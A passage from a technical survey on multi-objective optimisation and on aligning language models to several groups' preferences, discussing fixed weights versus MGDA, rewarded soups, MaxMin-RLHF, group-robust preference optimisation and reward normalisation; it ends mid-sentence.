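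The results favoured fixed weights more strongly when Romanian, with 610,000 training examples to French's 41 million, replaced Chinese. On new text, weights near 0.3 and 0.7 gave a model that was best for both languages, while the specialised methods settled near equal weights and did worse.

In their experiments, MGDA ran at 4.8 training steps per second, compared with 11.5 for fixed weights. A network four times as deep, trained with fixed weights, still ran at 5.5 steps per second and performed better on both languages. A developer with enough compute for MGDA could therefore train a larger model with fixed weights instead and help every group, at least where the groups are competing for capacity.

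### Models that no fixed weighting found

These experiments don't show that fixed weights can reach every useful model. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies a linear network with a shared layer and a separate output for each task. If the shared layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, one model is best for all of them, so the weights don't matter. If it is narrower, the tasks compete, and the frontier usually has dents that fixed weights can't reach. In a simple random model, the chance that fixed weights can trace the whole frontier shrinks roughly like $2^{-k^2}$ for $k$ tasks.

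They tested this on data from a robot arm, predicting the forces at three joints with a shared layer of width one. They fitted 100,000 models with randomly chosen weights on the three losses. These models clustered at the corners and edges of the frontier, where a model does well on one or two joints and badly on the rest. MGDA, run to convergence, found models in the middle, with losses that were more even across the joints. For a developer who wants a balanced model, this is the strongest evidence for the gradient methods.

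The analysis covers only an extreme case, though, of linear networks in which every task has the same inputs and the shared layer's width is either one or one less than the number of tasks. Hu and colleagues do not dispute Xin and colleagues' results, but they point out that the convex theorem cannot explain why fixed weights do so well on real networks, and that no existing theory does.

Hu and colleagues remedy this by choosing at random between two trained models for each query, as the learner in Diana and colleagues' game may do. The expected losses of these mixes lie on the straight line between the losses of the two models, which fills in every dent in the frontier, so fixed weights can reach all of it. For example, an even mix of B and C beats D for both groups. If developers can randomise in this way, being unable to reach D does not raise their expected loss. That inability still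 matters if each user must get consistent answers, or if the developer can run only one model.

### The question in 2025 and 2026

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, suspected that the critics had used overly easy problems. They compared equal weights with 15 alternatives, then tested the best on harder problems. The table shows the average change in performance compared with a separate network for each task.

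| Problem | Equal weights | Well-chosen fixed weights | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, one to classify and one to redraw | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes, three tasks | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Properties of molecules, 11 tasks | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Equal weights did clearly worse than the specialised methods on all three problems, but good fixed weights came close to the best specialised method. The gap between equal weights and the specialised methods was widest where the tasks' gradients agreed least. Gama and Grassi chose their fixed weights by first running a specialised method and recording where its weights settled. On the molecules, weights taken from one run gave results from about −50% to −95%, so the approach can be unstable.

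Both sides of the dispute therefore seem partly right. Changing the weights during training adds little, but a specialised method can find good weights with little compute when there are too many tasks to search for them directly. *AutoScale* (2025) identifies finding the weights efficiently as the main open problem for linear scalarization, and proposes a way to find them within a single training run.

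Language models are a harder test because developers train them by reinforcement learning rather than on fixed right answers. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, used nine methods, including linear weights, a smoothed weighted maximum, MGDA and Nash bargaining, to train small models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly every method while the answers became shorter and clearer. On Qwen3-1.7B, under the same procedure, most methods improved all three qualities, and accuracy fell only under linear weights.

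Lu and Jiang explain the losses with a formula. Let $r_a$ be the reward for objective $a$, and take covariances over the responses the model currently gives to a prompt. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the weighted reward changes the expected reward for objective $m$ by about

$$\eta \sum_a w_a \,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_a)$$

Suppose one reward represents North and the other South, with variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of −1.5. With equal weights, South's reward falls, because it changes in proportion to $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 1.5 = -0.25$. It rises only if South's weight is above 0.6. A group whose reward varies little across responses can thus see that reward fall under equal weights.

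Their own method raises an objective's weight only when its covariance with the training signal gets too low. On 500 competition problems, it reached a final accuracy of 43.5%, compared with 35.8% for linear weights, but this was still ten points below its peak. No method removed the problem, and the two Qwen models differed more from each other than most methods did. *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026) found similarly mixed results across image, generation and control problems. Multi-objective methods improved some measures over weighted sums, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers split up, scaled and combined the objectives.

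### Who settles the trade-off

For a developer who serves many people, a larger worry is that the starting point can determine which model these methods return. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, and the losses are $(\theta+1)^2$ for North and $(\theta-1)^2$ for South. Every value from −1 to 1 is Pareto-optimal. If MGDA starts at 3 and takes small steps, it moves down to 1 and stops, because South's gradient is zero there. South's loss is then 0 and North's is 4. If it starts at −3, it stops at −1 and the losses are reversed. If it starts anywhere between −1 and 1, it doesn't move at all. Minimizing the equally weighted sum of the losses gives 0 from every start, with a loss of 1 for each group.

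So the starting point determines which group gets its best model, though nobody chose it for that purpose. Kurin and colleagues note that Nash bargaining can stop at the same points as MGDA. When developers fine-tune a language model, the starting point is the pretrained model, which already reflects each group's share of the training text. A method that takes only steps that help every group will tend to preserve any advantage a group got from its share.

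MGDA's result also depends on the units of each loss. It usually lowers the losses at equal rates, so if the developer in the two-parameter example recorded South's loss in units half the size, North's loss would fall twice as fast as South's in the original units. Nash bargaining doesn't depend on the units, but it treats all bargainers alike, which is itself a choice about whose interests count. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) reports that methods which return a single model usually treat all objectives as equally important. That may suit depth estimation and object labelling, but it gives a group of a thousand people the same importance as a group of a million.

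Comparisons between methods also contain an implicit weighting. Xin and colleagues found that MGDA did better than PCGrad when French had 90% of the weight in the evaluation, but worse when the weights were equal, because the methods had reached different points on the same frontier.

Some later versions let the developer state a preference. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) gives each task its own bargaining power, and *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) adapts conflict-averse descent to language models with user-specified weights. These versions make the trade-off more explicit, but someone must again choose the weights. The weights in a fixed weighted sum are at least written down, so the people affected can object to them.

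### Choosing the trade-off after training

Instead of fixing the weights before training, a developer can produce many models cheaply and let people compare them. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from one pretrained network and fine-tune a separate copy for each reward. They then average the copies' parameters:

$$\theta_\lambda = \sum_a \lambda_a \theta_a$$

Each choice of $\lambda$ on the simplex gives a new network without further training. A soup needs one training run per reward, whereas tracing the frontier with weighted sums needs one per weighting.

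Averaging parameters works here because the copies start from the same pretrained network and stay close to it. For two arbitrary networks, it would normally produce nonsense. Rame and colleagues' first working hypothesis is that, for each reward, the averaged network scores at least as well as the same average of the copies' scores. That average is the expected reward from choosing a copy at random for each query. If the hypothesis holds, a soup is at least as good for everyone as Hu and colleagues' random mix, and it needs only one network at a time. Their second hypothesis is that the soups trace the whole Pareto frontier.

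They tested both methods on LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, using two reward models for summaries, one for completeness and one for factual accuracy. They measured the area between each frontier and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On news articles, soups scored 0.367 and separately trained weighted sums 0.340. On Reddit posts, soups were slightly ahead, at 1.176 against 1.186. Soups therefore came close to separate training, which takes more compute. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) objects that such merging depends on good performance all along the straight path between the networks, and that it struggles when the set of good solutions is not convex. Rame and colleagues agree that performance along the path does not hold up for networks trained from scratch.

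They argue that choosing $\lambda$ after training is fairer and more transparent than having engineers decide beforehand. If every user can have a different soup, much of the conflict between groups disappears. If everyone must share one model, somebody still has to choose $\lambda$, and its entries are proportions of parameters, not weights on the groups' losses. A developer could instead measure each group's loss for a hundred soups and rank them with the intersection ranking. The admissible set would then openly rule out some soups, leaving a choice between models that people could try for themselves.

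## Robust training of language models on several groups' preferences

Rewarded soups need a reward model for each group, a learned function that scores a response by how much the group would like it. Developers usually start with only a large set of comparisons in which annotators picked the better of two responses. Turning those comparisons into rewards settles part of the trade-off between groups, often before anyone has discussed how much weight each group should get.

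### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF has three steps. The developer first fine-tunes a language model on good examples, which gives a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Annotators then compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a reward model $r$ to their choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of someone preferring response $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference in reward:

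$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If the difference is 1, people pick the better response 73% of the time, and if it is 2, they do so 88% of the time. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler term keeps the policy near the reference, and $\beta$ now stands for the strength of this penalty. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one response's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities is multiplied by about 7.4. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that small errors in combining people's preferences can therefore grow into large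 changes in what the model writes.

### Pooled comparisons as an election

Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons and ignores who made them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda score is its average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative.

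The proof is short. Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each response any reward. Setting the derivative of the training loss with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

where $z$ is a random alternative. The left side is how often $y$ really wins, and the right side is how often the reward model predicts it will. The right side rises with $r(y)$, so the response with the higher Borda score always gets the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments in 1929.

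In the four-model example, suppose that annotators compare the models and always prefer the one with the lower loss for their group. Annotators in North rank the models A, B, D, C, and those in South rank them in reverse. If a share $s$ of the annotators live in South, the Borda scores are $1-s$ for A, $(2-s)/3$ for B, $(1+s)/3$ for D and $s$ for C. A comes first if most annotators live in North, and C comes first if most live in South. The comparisons don't measure how strongly each group prefers one model to another, so B never comes first, even when South's weight is between 0.545 and 0.615 and B has the lowest weighted loss.

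Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which this does harm. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns not to mention the grant. Most users gain slightly, but the students who need the grant lose a great deal.

The result also depends on which responses are in the pool. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer X to Y, so X has the higher reward. Now add a paraphrase of Y that everyone likes slightly less. X still wins 60% of its comparisons, but Y wins 40% of its comparisons with X and all of its comparisons with the paraphrase, or 70% on average. Y now has the higher reward. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this can easily happen. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with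 close neighbours, but someone must decide what counts as close.

Real reward models can also rank responses differently from the Borda order, because they use the same parameters to score every response. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model with a restricted form can rank $y'$ above $y$ even when every annotator prefers $y$.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The distributions revealed the conflict between the two criteria, and judging responses by the lower end of their scores made the reward model much less likely to prefer harmful answers to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). This approach hedges across hidden groups without needing to identify them.

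To train for particular groups, the developer needs to know which comparisons came from the same person. If each annotator makes only one comparison, a population indifferent between two responses produces the same data as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough, under mild assumptions, to recover how preferences vary across the population.

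### A reward model for each cluster of annotators

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model must differ from a group's own reward model by at least some minimum amount. This minimum grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the annotators shrinks. They call this an impossibility result, but it compares the shared policy with one made for the group alone, which no shared policy can match for every group if the groups want different things. Their method therefore aims to treat the groups more evenly.

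The first stage finds the groups. Starting with several reward models, the developer repeats two steps until the assignments stop changing:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives that person's choices the highest probability.
2. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it.

The second stage trains the policy. In each round, the developer estimates the expected reward of every cluster, picks the cluster with the lowest, and takes a reinforcement learning step towards what that cluster's reward model favours. The objective is

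$$\max_\pi \Big( \min_a \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_a(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big)$$

where $r_a$ is the reward model of cluster $a$. This is group DRO with rewards in place of losses, and the admissible set is again the full simplex. The algorithm jumps to the worst-served group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues had found could be unstable.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2, using it to write film reviews. In their simulated population, 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the max-min policy produced reviews that were both positive and short.

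They then used the seven-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators who had two opposing sets of preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other 10 to 1, it correctly predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The clustering sorted all the simulated annotators correctly after four rounds.

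The next table shows, for one of three datasets, how often GPT-4 preferred each trained policy's answers to the original model's when judging by each group's tastes.

| Training | First group, % | Second group, % |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min, two reward models | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| One reward model, annotators 1 to 1 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| One reward model, annotators 10 to 1 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

The minority's win rate rose from 45.0% to 55.6%, but the clustering ran on evenly divided annotators, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. In that comparison, the second group gained 2.9 points, and the corresponding gains on the other two datasets were 8.0 and 2.0 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven points. The results point in the same direction on all three datasets, but they are mostly evidence that unequal numbers of annotators do harm, which a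 developer can correct by reweighting. These are early results from small models and simulated people whose preferences divided neatly into two groups.

### Group robust preference optimization

MaxMin-RLHF needs several reward models and an unstable, expensive round of reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids both by using the formula for the best policy in reverse. If $\pi$ is the best policy for some reward, that reward must be $\beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the developer can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss is

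$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\Big)$$

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) minimise the average of this loss in the group where that average is highest. They update the group weights and the policy as in group DRO, using one comparison per step. Both updates correct for the group's size, so a group with few comparisons doesn't lose influence. If the developer trains only the last layer of the network, the problem is convex and the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps.

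They tested the method on Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. For each question, the preferred response was the most common answer in that country and the rejected response was another answer chosen at random. They replaced the DPO loss with a squared loss that discourages the policy from becoming too certain. Compared with the same training without group weights, the robust version lowered the highest loss of any country, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries.

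The model initially served two of the five groups worse than the others, and the method gave those two more weight. If the groups follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, which had more data than India or China. In that case, reweighting by sample size would not have addressed the problem. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little benefit when groups are equal in size and similar in difficulty.

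The prompt also named the country, so the model could learn to give Nigerians and Japanese different answers to the same question. The groups competed only for the network's capacity and for emphasis during training, and a large enough model could in principle satisfy all of them. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about the case where everyone must get the same answer. The experiment also represents each country by its most common opinion, so people with less common opinions have no influence on the result.

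### Choosing the weights during generation

A developer can also leave the model as it is and hedge while it writes. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, do this with rewards for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, though the rewards could equally stand for groups. For each quality they train a value function, which predicts from an unfinished response what reward the finished one will get. The model then writes in blocks of 16 tokens:

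1. Draw 16 candidate blocks from the reference model.
2. Predict every reward for every candidate.
3. Find the weights on the full simplex that are worst for the model, given these candidates.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest weighted value under those weights, and move on to the next block.

The third step minimises

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\exp\Big(\lambda \sum_a w_a V_a(z)\Big)\Big]$$

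over $w$, where $V_a(z)$ is the predicted reward for quality $a$ if the model continues with block $z$. The function is convex and has only as many variables as there are rewards, so solving it is fast. A large $\lambda$ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest reward, and a small one spreads it almost evenly.

In theory, the solution to this problem is to choose randomly between blocks, but the method keeps only one. As in training with fixed weights, it can therefore choose a lopsided candidate over a balanced one. Later blocks can make up for this, which may be one reason short blocks worked better than long ones in one of the experiments.

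That experiment used prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o scored each response on both qualities, and a response won if the lower of its two scores beat the lower of the two scores for the reference model's response. The robust method won 59.1% of the time and equal weights won 57.6%. With about a thousand prompts, this 1.5-point gap is close to the sampling error. Computing the weights added less than 4.5% to the running time of equal weights, but both methods took about ten times as long as ordinary generation because of the extra candidates. A model trained to imitate the robust responses avoided this slowdown and still won 57.9% of the time. With up to ten values, such as autonomy and compassion, the robust method still had a higher worst-case reward than equal weights, though both did worse as the number of values grew.

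### Hedging over the preferences themselves

The methods so far treat each group's rewards as known and guard against uncertainty in the weights. Nash learning from human feedback replaces rewards with a table of pairwise preferences, whose entries give the share of people who prefer one response to another. The developer looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. One policy beats another if people prefer its responses more than half the time.

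Nash learning can handle cycles, which no single reward can represent. If a third of annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y, then two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds Y to Z, and two thirds Z to X. Nash learning gives each response a probability of one third. But if one response beats every other by majority, Nash learning gives it a probability of one, apart from the effect of the penalty. In the four-model example, it would pick A whenever North has a majority, as the Borda count does.

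Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, add a set of possible preference tables. Let $p^*$ be the estimated table. The admissible tables $p$ are those whose total Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p^*$, summed over all pairs of responses, is at most a budget $\rho$. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu \min_{p:\, D(p \| p^*) \le \rho} P_p(\pi \succ \nu)$$

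with penalties for moving $\pi$ or the rival $\nu$ away from the reference policy. Small majorities are cheap to overturn. Moving a preference of 52% to an even split uses 0.0008 of the budget, while moving one of 70% uses 0.087. With a budget of 0.05, the adversary could reverse the first but not the second, so the policy learns not to depend on narrow majorities that might be noise.

This problem is too hard to solve exactly in general, so Ahmed and colleagues simultaneously update the policy, its rival, the preference table, and a multiplier that penalizes the adversary for exceeding the budget. For a fixed list of responses, they prove that the average policy over the rounds comes close to the best robust one. Their version for free-form text follows the same steps with sampled responses, but the proof doesn't cover it.

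In 60 small games, each with one narrow majority and two wide ones, the robust policy closed 91% to 97% of the gap between ordinary Nash learning and the best possible worst-case result when the training budget matched the test budget. A policy trained for a budget of 0.4 hedged too much when the real budget was 0.1 or less, and did worse on average than ordinary Nash learning.

A second test, closer to the problem of several groups, simulated three groups that preferred thorough, concise or balanced continuations of film reviews. The true mix of the groups was uncertain. In every setting of the main comparison, the simulated population preferred the robust policy to ordinary Nash learning under at least 76.6% of the sampled mixes. This figure counts the mixes that favoured the robust policy but doesn't measure how strongly they did. The smallest training budget, 0.01, gave the best results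 even for mixes much further than that from the training mix. In the last test, three outside language models judged summaries of forum posts. The robust policy won 57.7% to 73.2% of the time in five of six cases and tied in the sixth.

Knowing who the user is can make much of this hedging unnecessary. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) trains a policy that can see which of several named, possibly overlapping groups each user belongs to. The paper guarantees that no fixed mix of responses would beat the policy by more than a small margin in any group. Worst-group training, by contrast, controls only the highest training loss among the groups.

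They measure success by distortion, the best average utility that a fixed mix of responses could give a group divided by what the policy gives it. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and a person's chance of preferring the better of two responses is $\sigma(\kappa d)$, where $d$ is the difference in utility. With enough data, their method keeps every group's distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\kappa+1}{e^\kappa-1}$$

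This is about 1.08 for $\kappa = 1$ and 2.5 for $\kappa = 5$, and no method can guarantee a lower value from one comparison per person. More reliable choices make the bound worse because they reveal less about how much better one response is than the other. If people always choose the better response, as the annotators in the four-model example do, their choices don't reveal this at all.

The worst-off group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, on human ratings of four coffees with one simulated comparison per person for training. That group therefore got about 93% of the utility of its best fixed mix instead of 78%. Like Ramesh and colleagues' method, this method works only where different users can receive different answers.

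### Rewards without a common zero or unit

Like worst-case loss, the max-min rule requires the groups' rewards to have a common zero and a common unit. Comparisons don't provide a common zero, because adding a constant to all of a group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices. The Bradley–Terry model does fix a unit, but that unit measures how consistently a group chooses. If people in North pick one response over another 90% of the time and people in South do so 60% of the time, the reward gaps are 2.2 and 0.4. North's gap may be larger because people there care more about the difference, or because South's annotators were in a hurry.

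Suppose one policy gives North a reward of 1.0 and South 0.6, and another gives North 0.7 and South 0.8. The max-min rule picks the second. If the developer adds 1 to all of South's rewards, or doubles them, the rule picks the first, even though nobody's preferences between responses have changed.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to set the zero point of a reward scale. A developer can subtract the average reward of sampled responses, or measure rewards relative to a known response such as "I don't know". Both are conventions, and choosing a different one can change which group counts as worst off. Rescaling rewards also has risks. According to *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), standardising rewards can shift training towards the dominant preferences when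 groups' rewards differ in spread.

In *MPO*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) note that if one reward model scores every response lower than the others do, the max-min policy depends largely on that model alone. They subtract $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r_a(y)/\beta}]$ from each group's reward. This is the highest value that the penalised RLHF objective can reach for that group alone, so their method in effect minimises worst-case regret. The result no longer depends on where each reward scale has its zero, but it still depends on the unit chosen for each scale.

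The best policy under this objective is a weighted product of the policies trained for each group, $\pi \propto \prod_a \pi_a^{\lambda_a}$, so the developer only has to find the weights $\lambda_a$, without further reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues tested the method with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour in place of groups. The table shows each model's lowest win rate over the reference model across the three qualities, as judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

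| Method | Weak penalty ($\beta = 0.1$) | Strong penalty ($\beta = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal soup of three models | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| Wang and colleagues' product | 46.3 | 53.1 |

MaxMin-RLHF is designed to raise the lowest reward. Wang and colleagues standardised its rewards, but its lowest win rate was still no better than that of a simple average of three models. Its reward models evidently didn't measure exactly what the judges valued.

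### Noise that attracts the worst-case rule

Errors in the reward models do more damage under a worst-case rule than under an average, where they partly cancel. Suppose a policy serves ten groups equally well and each estimated reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest estimate will then be about 0.15 below the truth on average, and training will favour the group with that estimate. More training doesn't correct an error in a fixed reward model. Errors will tend to be largest for small groups, which have fewer comparisons to learn from.

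The reward model's errors also change as the policy trains. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes how a policy in training produces increasingly varied responses that the reward model scores unreliably, and how a single wrongly extreme score can then distort an update. A policy that trains mainly on one small group's reward model has more opportunity to exploit that model's mistakes.

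Methods without reward models face a related problem, because disagreement within a group raises the lowest loss a model can reach on that group's data. This minimum is about 0.20 nats if 95% of the group's members agree on each comparison, and about 0.61 if only 70% agree. As with noisy outcomes in prediction, minimising the highest loss would then favour the divided group, and minimising the highest regret would correct this.

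### Clusters that nobody would recognise

Chakraborty and colleagues built their data to contain two groups, so they knew how many there were. With real annotators, the developer has to choose the number of clusters, and that choice affects which group can have the lowest reward. Splitting a cluster in two can change the policy, just as splitting North changed the choice among the four models.

A cluster might consist of people who share a language or a religion, but it might also consist of people who like bullet points or who clicked at random. A cluster of random clickers could disrupt the training. Its reward model would give nearly the same reward to every response, because its members chose among responses at random. If that reward happened to be lower than the other clusters' rewards, the algorithm would pick this cluster in every round, and only the penalty would drive the update,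 pulling the policy back towards the reference.

Even careful annotators in the same cluster may not think of themselves as a group. If they don't, nobody can say whether the reward model represents them fairly, or argue that they deserve priority. Each annotator must also belong entirely to one cluster, although the same person may want short answers about cooking and long ones about medicine. An annotator who wanted more influence could give answers that create a badly served cluster.

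Named groups are easier to defend in public, but they may represent individuals poorly. Son and colleagues cite evidence that demographic information does not necessarily predict what a person wants from a model. Halpern and colleagues skip the clustering and instead fit a small set of reward models to match the population's split on each comparison. If 30% of people prefer a response, reward models with about 30% of the total weight should prefer it too. A developer can then sample from the resulting policies in proportion to their weights, so that a minority view appears about as often as people hold it. This method doesn't prioritize the worst-off, but it also doesn't let a few annotators control the whole policy just because an algorithm put them in their own cluster.

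## Combining many people's policies without a common scale

Each reward model fitted to a cluster of annotators has its own unit, and each group's losses may too. Suppose the developer in the four-model example halves the unit used for North's losses, which doubles all of them. The worst-group losses are then 0.60 for A, 0.50 for B, 0.76 for C and 0.72 for D, so worst-group training picks B instead of C, even though nobody in either group has changed their mind about any of the models.

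Watching people more closely doesn't put their rewards on a common scale, because someone pursuing a reward would act the same way if every reward were doubled or increased by a constant. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, therefore look for ways to combine people's aims that don't depend on the unit or zero point of anyone's rewards. Pairwise comparisons similarly don't fully determine the values in a reward model fitted to them, so developers must either impose a normalisation or use the model only to rank responses, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains.

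### Which rules survive a change of scale

| Rule | Same choice if one group's unit changes | Same choice if one group's zero point changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with fixed weights | No | Yes |
| Lowest worst-group loss | No | No |
| Lowest worst-case regret | No | Yes |
| Highest product of rewards | Yes | No |
| Highest product of gains over a fallback | Yes | Yes |
| Pareto ranking, or a vote on rankings | Yes | Yes |

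*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the product of rewards, known as Nash welfare, to whole policies. As with Nash bargaining between tasks, changing the unit doesn't affect which policy is chosen. Measuring gains from a fallback also removes the dependence on the zero point, but someone must choose the fallback. B has the highest product if the fallback is each group's worst loss among the four models, while C has the highest if it is a loss of 0.60 for both groups.

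Without a common scale, the intersection ranking still holds only over the full simplex of weights, where it is the Pareto ranking. Over a narrower set, the developer can treat the unit as another source of uncertainty. If equal weights would be right with the correct unit, and North's correct unit could be anything from half to twice the recorded one, then South's weight ranges from one third to two thirds. Over that range, A, B and C all rank above D, and none of the three ranks above another.

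### Normalising each person's utilities

A common remedy gives each group's worst option the value 0 and its best the value 1, then adds up the values. In the four-model example, B gets a total of 1.07, A and C get 1.00, and D gets 0.72. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive this rule from axioms. They require the social ranking to obey the standard axioms for choice under risk, favour whatever helps someone and harms nobody, and ignore who holds which preference. They then relax one of two conditions behind Arrow's impossibility theorem. Depending on which condition they relax, the 0 and 1 are set by either the options currently available or all possible options.

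The difference can determine whether someone lives, as in an example from Pearce. Four kindergarten children would each get 1,001 toys under option x and 1,000 under option y. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. If x and y are the only options, every child gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so x wins by four to one. If the possible options include the death of each child, the first four score y almost as high as x, and y wins.

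*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the developer adds a model with losses of 0.50 for North and 0.60 for South. A is better for North and equally good for South, so the new model should not affect the choice. But it stretches North's scale, which makes the differences between the other models smaller on that scale. C's total is now 1.30 and B's is 1.20, so the choice moves from B to C.

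There are also many other ways to put people on one scale. Sen objected that giving the worst option 0 and the sum of all options 1 is just as symmetrical as the zero-one rule. With a fixed number of options, this makes the distance from the worst option to the average equal for everyone. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* examines several such methods and tentatively favours giving everyone's utilities the same variance, as the best account of giving everyone an equal say. Applied to the four models, each method amounts to a weight for South:

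| Quantity made equal for both groups | Weight on South | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from worst to average | 0.517 | A |
| Distance from worst to best | 0.583 | B |
| Variance | 0.612 | B |
| Distance from average to best | 0.641 | C |

So normalising fixes the disputed weights without anyone discussing them. Listing an option twice can also change the result of the variance method. If the developer lists D a second time, South's weight rises to 0.625 and the choice moves from B to C. Of the five methods in a table in the blog post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, only the zero-one rule is unaffected by duplicate options.

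Normalising separately for each decision can also produce circular group preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When there are only two options, all these methods put the same gap between them for everyone who prefers one, so the sum becomes a majority vote, which can produce such cycles. *Statistical normalization methods* therefore favours one scale across all the decisions somebody might face. However, according to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any normalisation that always reaches Pareto-optimal outcomes either depends on irrelevant options or makes one person a dictator.

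Language model developers already use variance normalisation when they combine rewards. One popular algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to a prompt, adds up each response's rewards and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that a reward with a large scale can dominate this divisor. *GDPO* (2026) instead standardises each reward separately before adding them. If each reward represented a group of people, every group's rewards would then have the same variance over the sampled responses, so the implied weights would change from prompt to prompt. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls this a form of implicit reward weighting.

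*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* asked each person about 40 questions comparing the long-run outcomes of policies for allocating donor hearts. It fixes the scale of each person's utility by making either the weights on outcomes or their squares sum to one. Both methods rank policies the same way for one person, but they can give different rankings when utilities are summed over several people. Measured by the combined utility, current American policy achieved 66% of the best value attainable with hindsight, and the paper's optimised policy achieved 95%. Both figures depend on how the paper puts people's utilities on one scale.

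### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues use only each person's ranking of policies instead of adding utilities. In their set-up, a system moves between states by taking actions. The states and actions are the same for everyone, but each person has their own rewards. Ordinary voting would require people to rank every policy, which is infeasible because 243 states and six actions give about $10^{189}$ policies, even counting only those that don't randomise.

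They describe each policy by its visit frequencies $d(s,a)$, the share of time it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Person $i$'s average reward is then linear in these frequencies:

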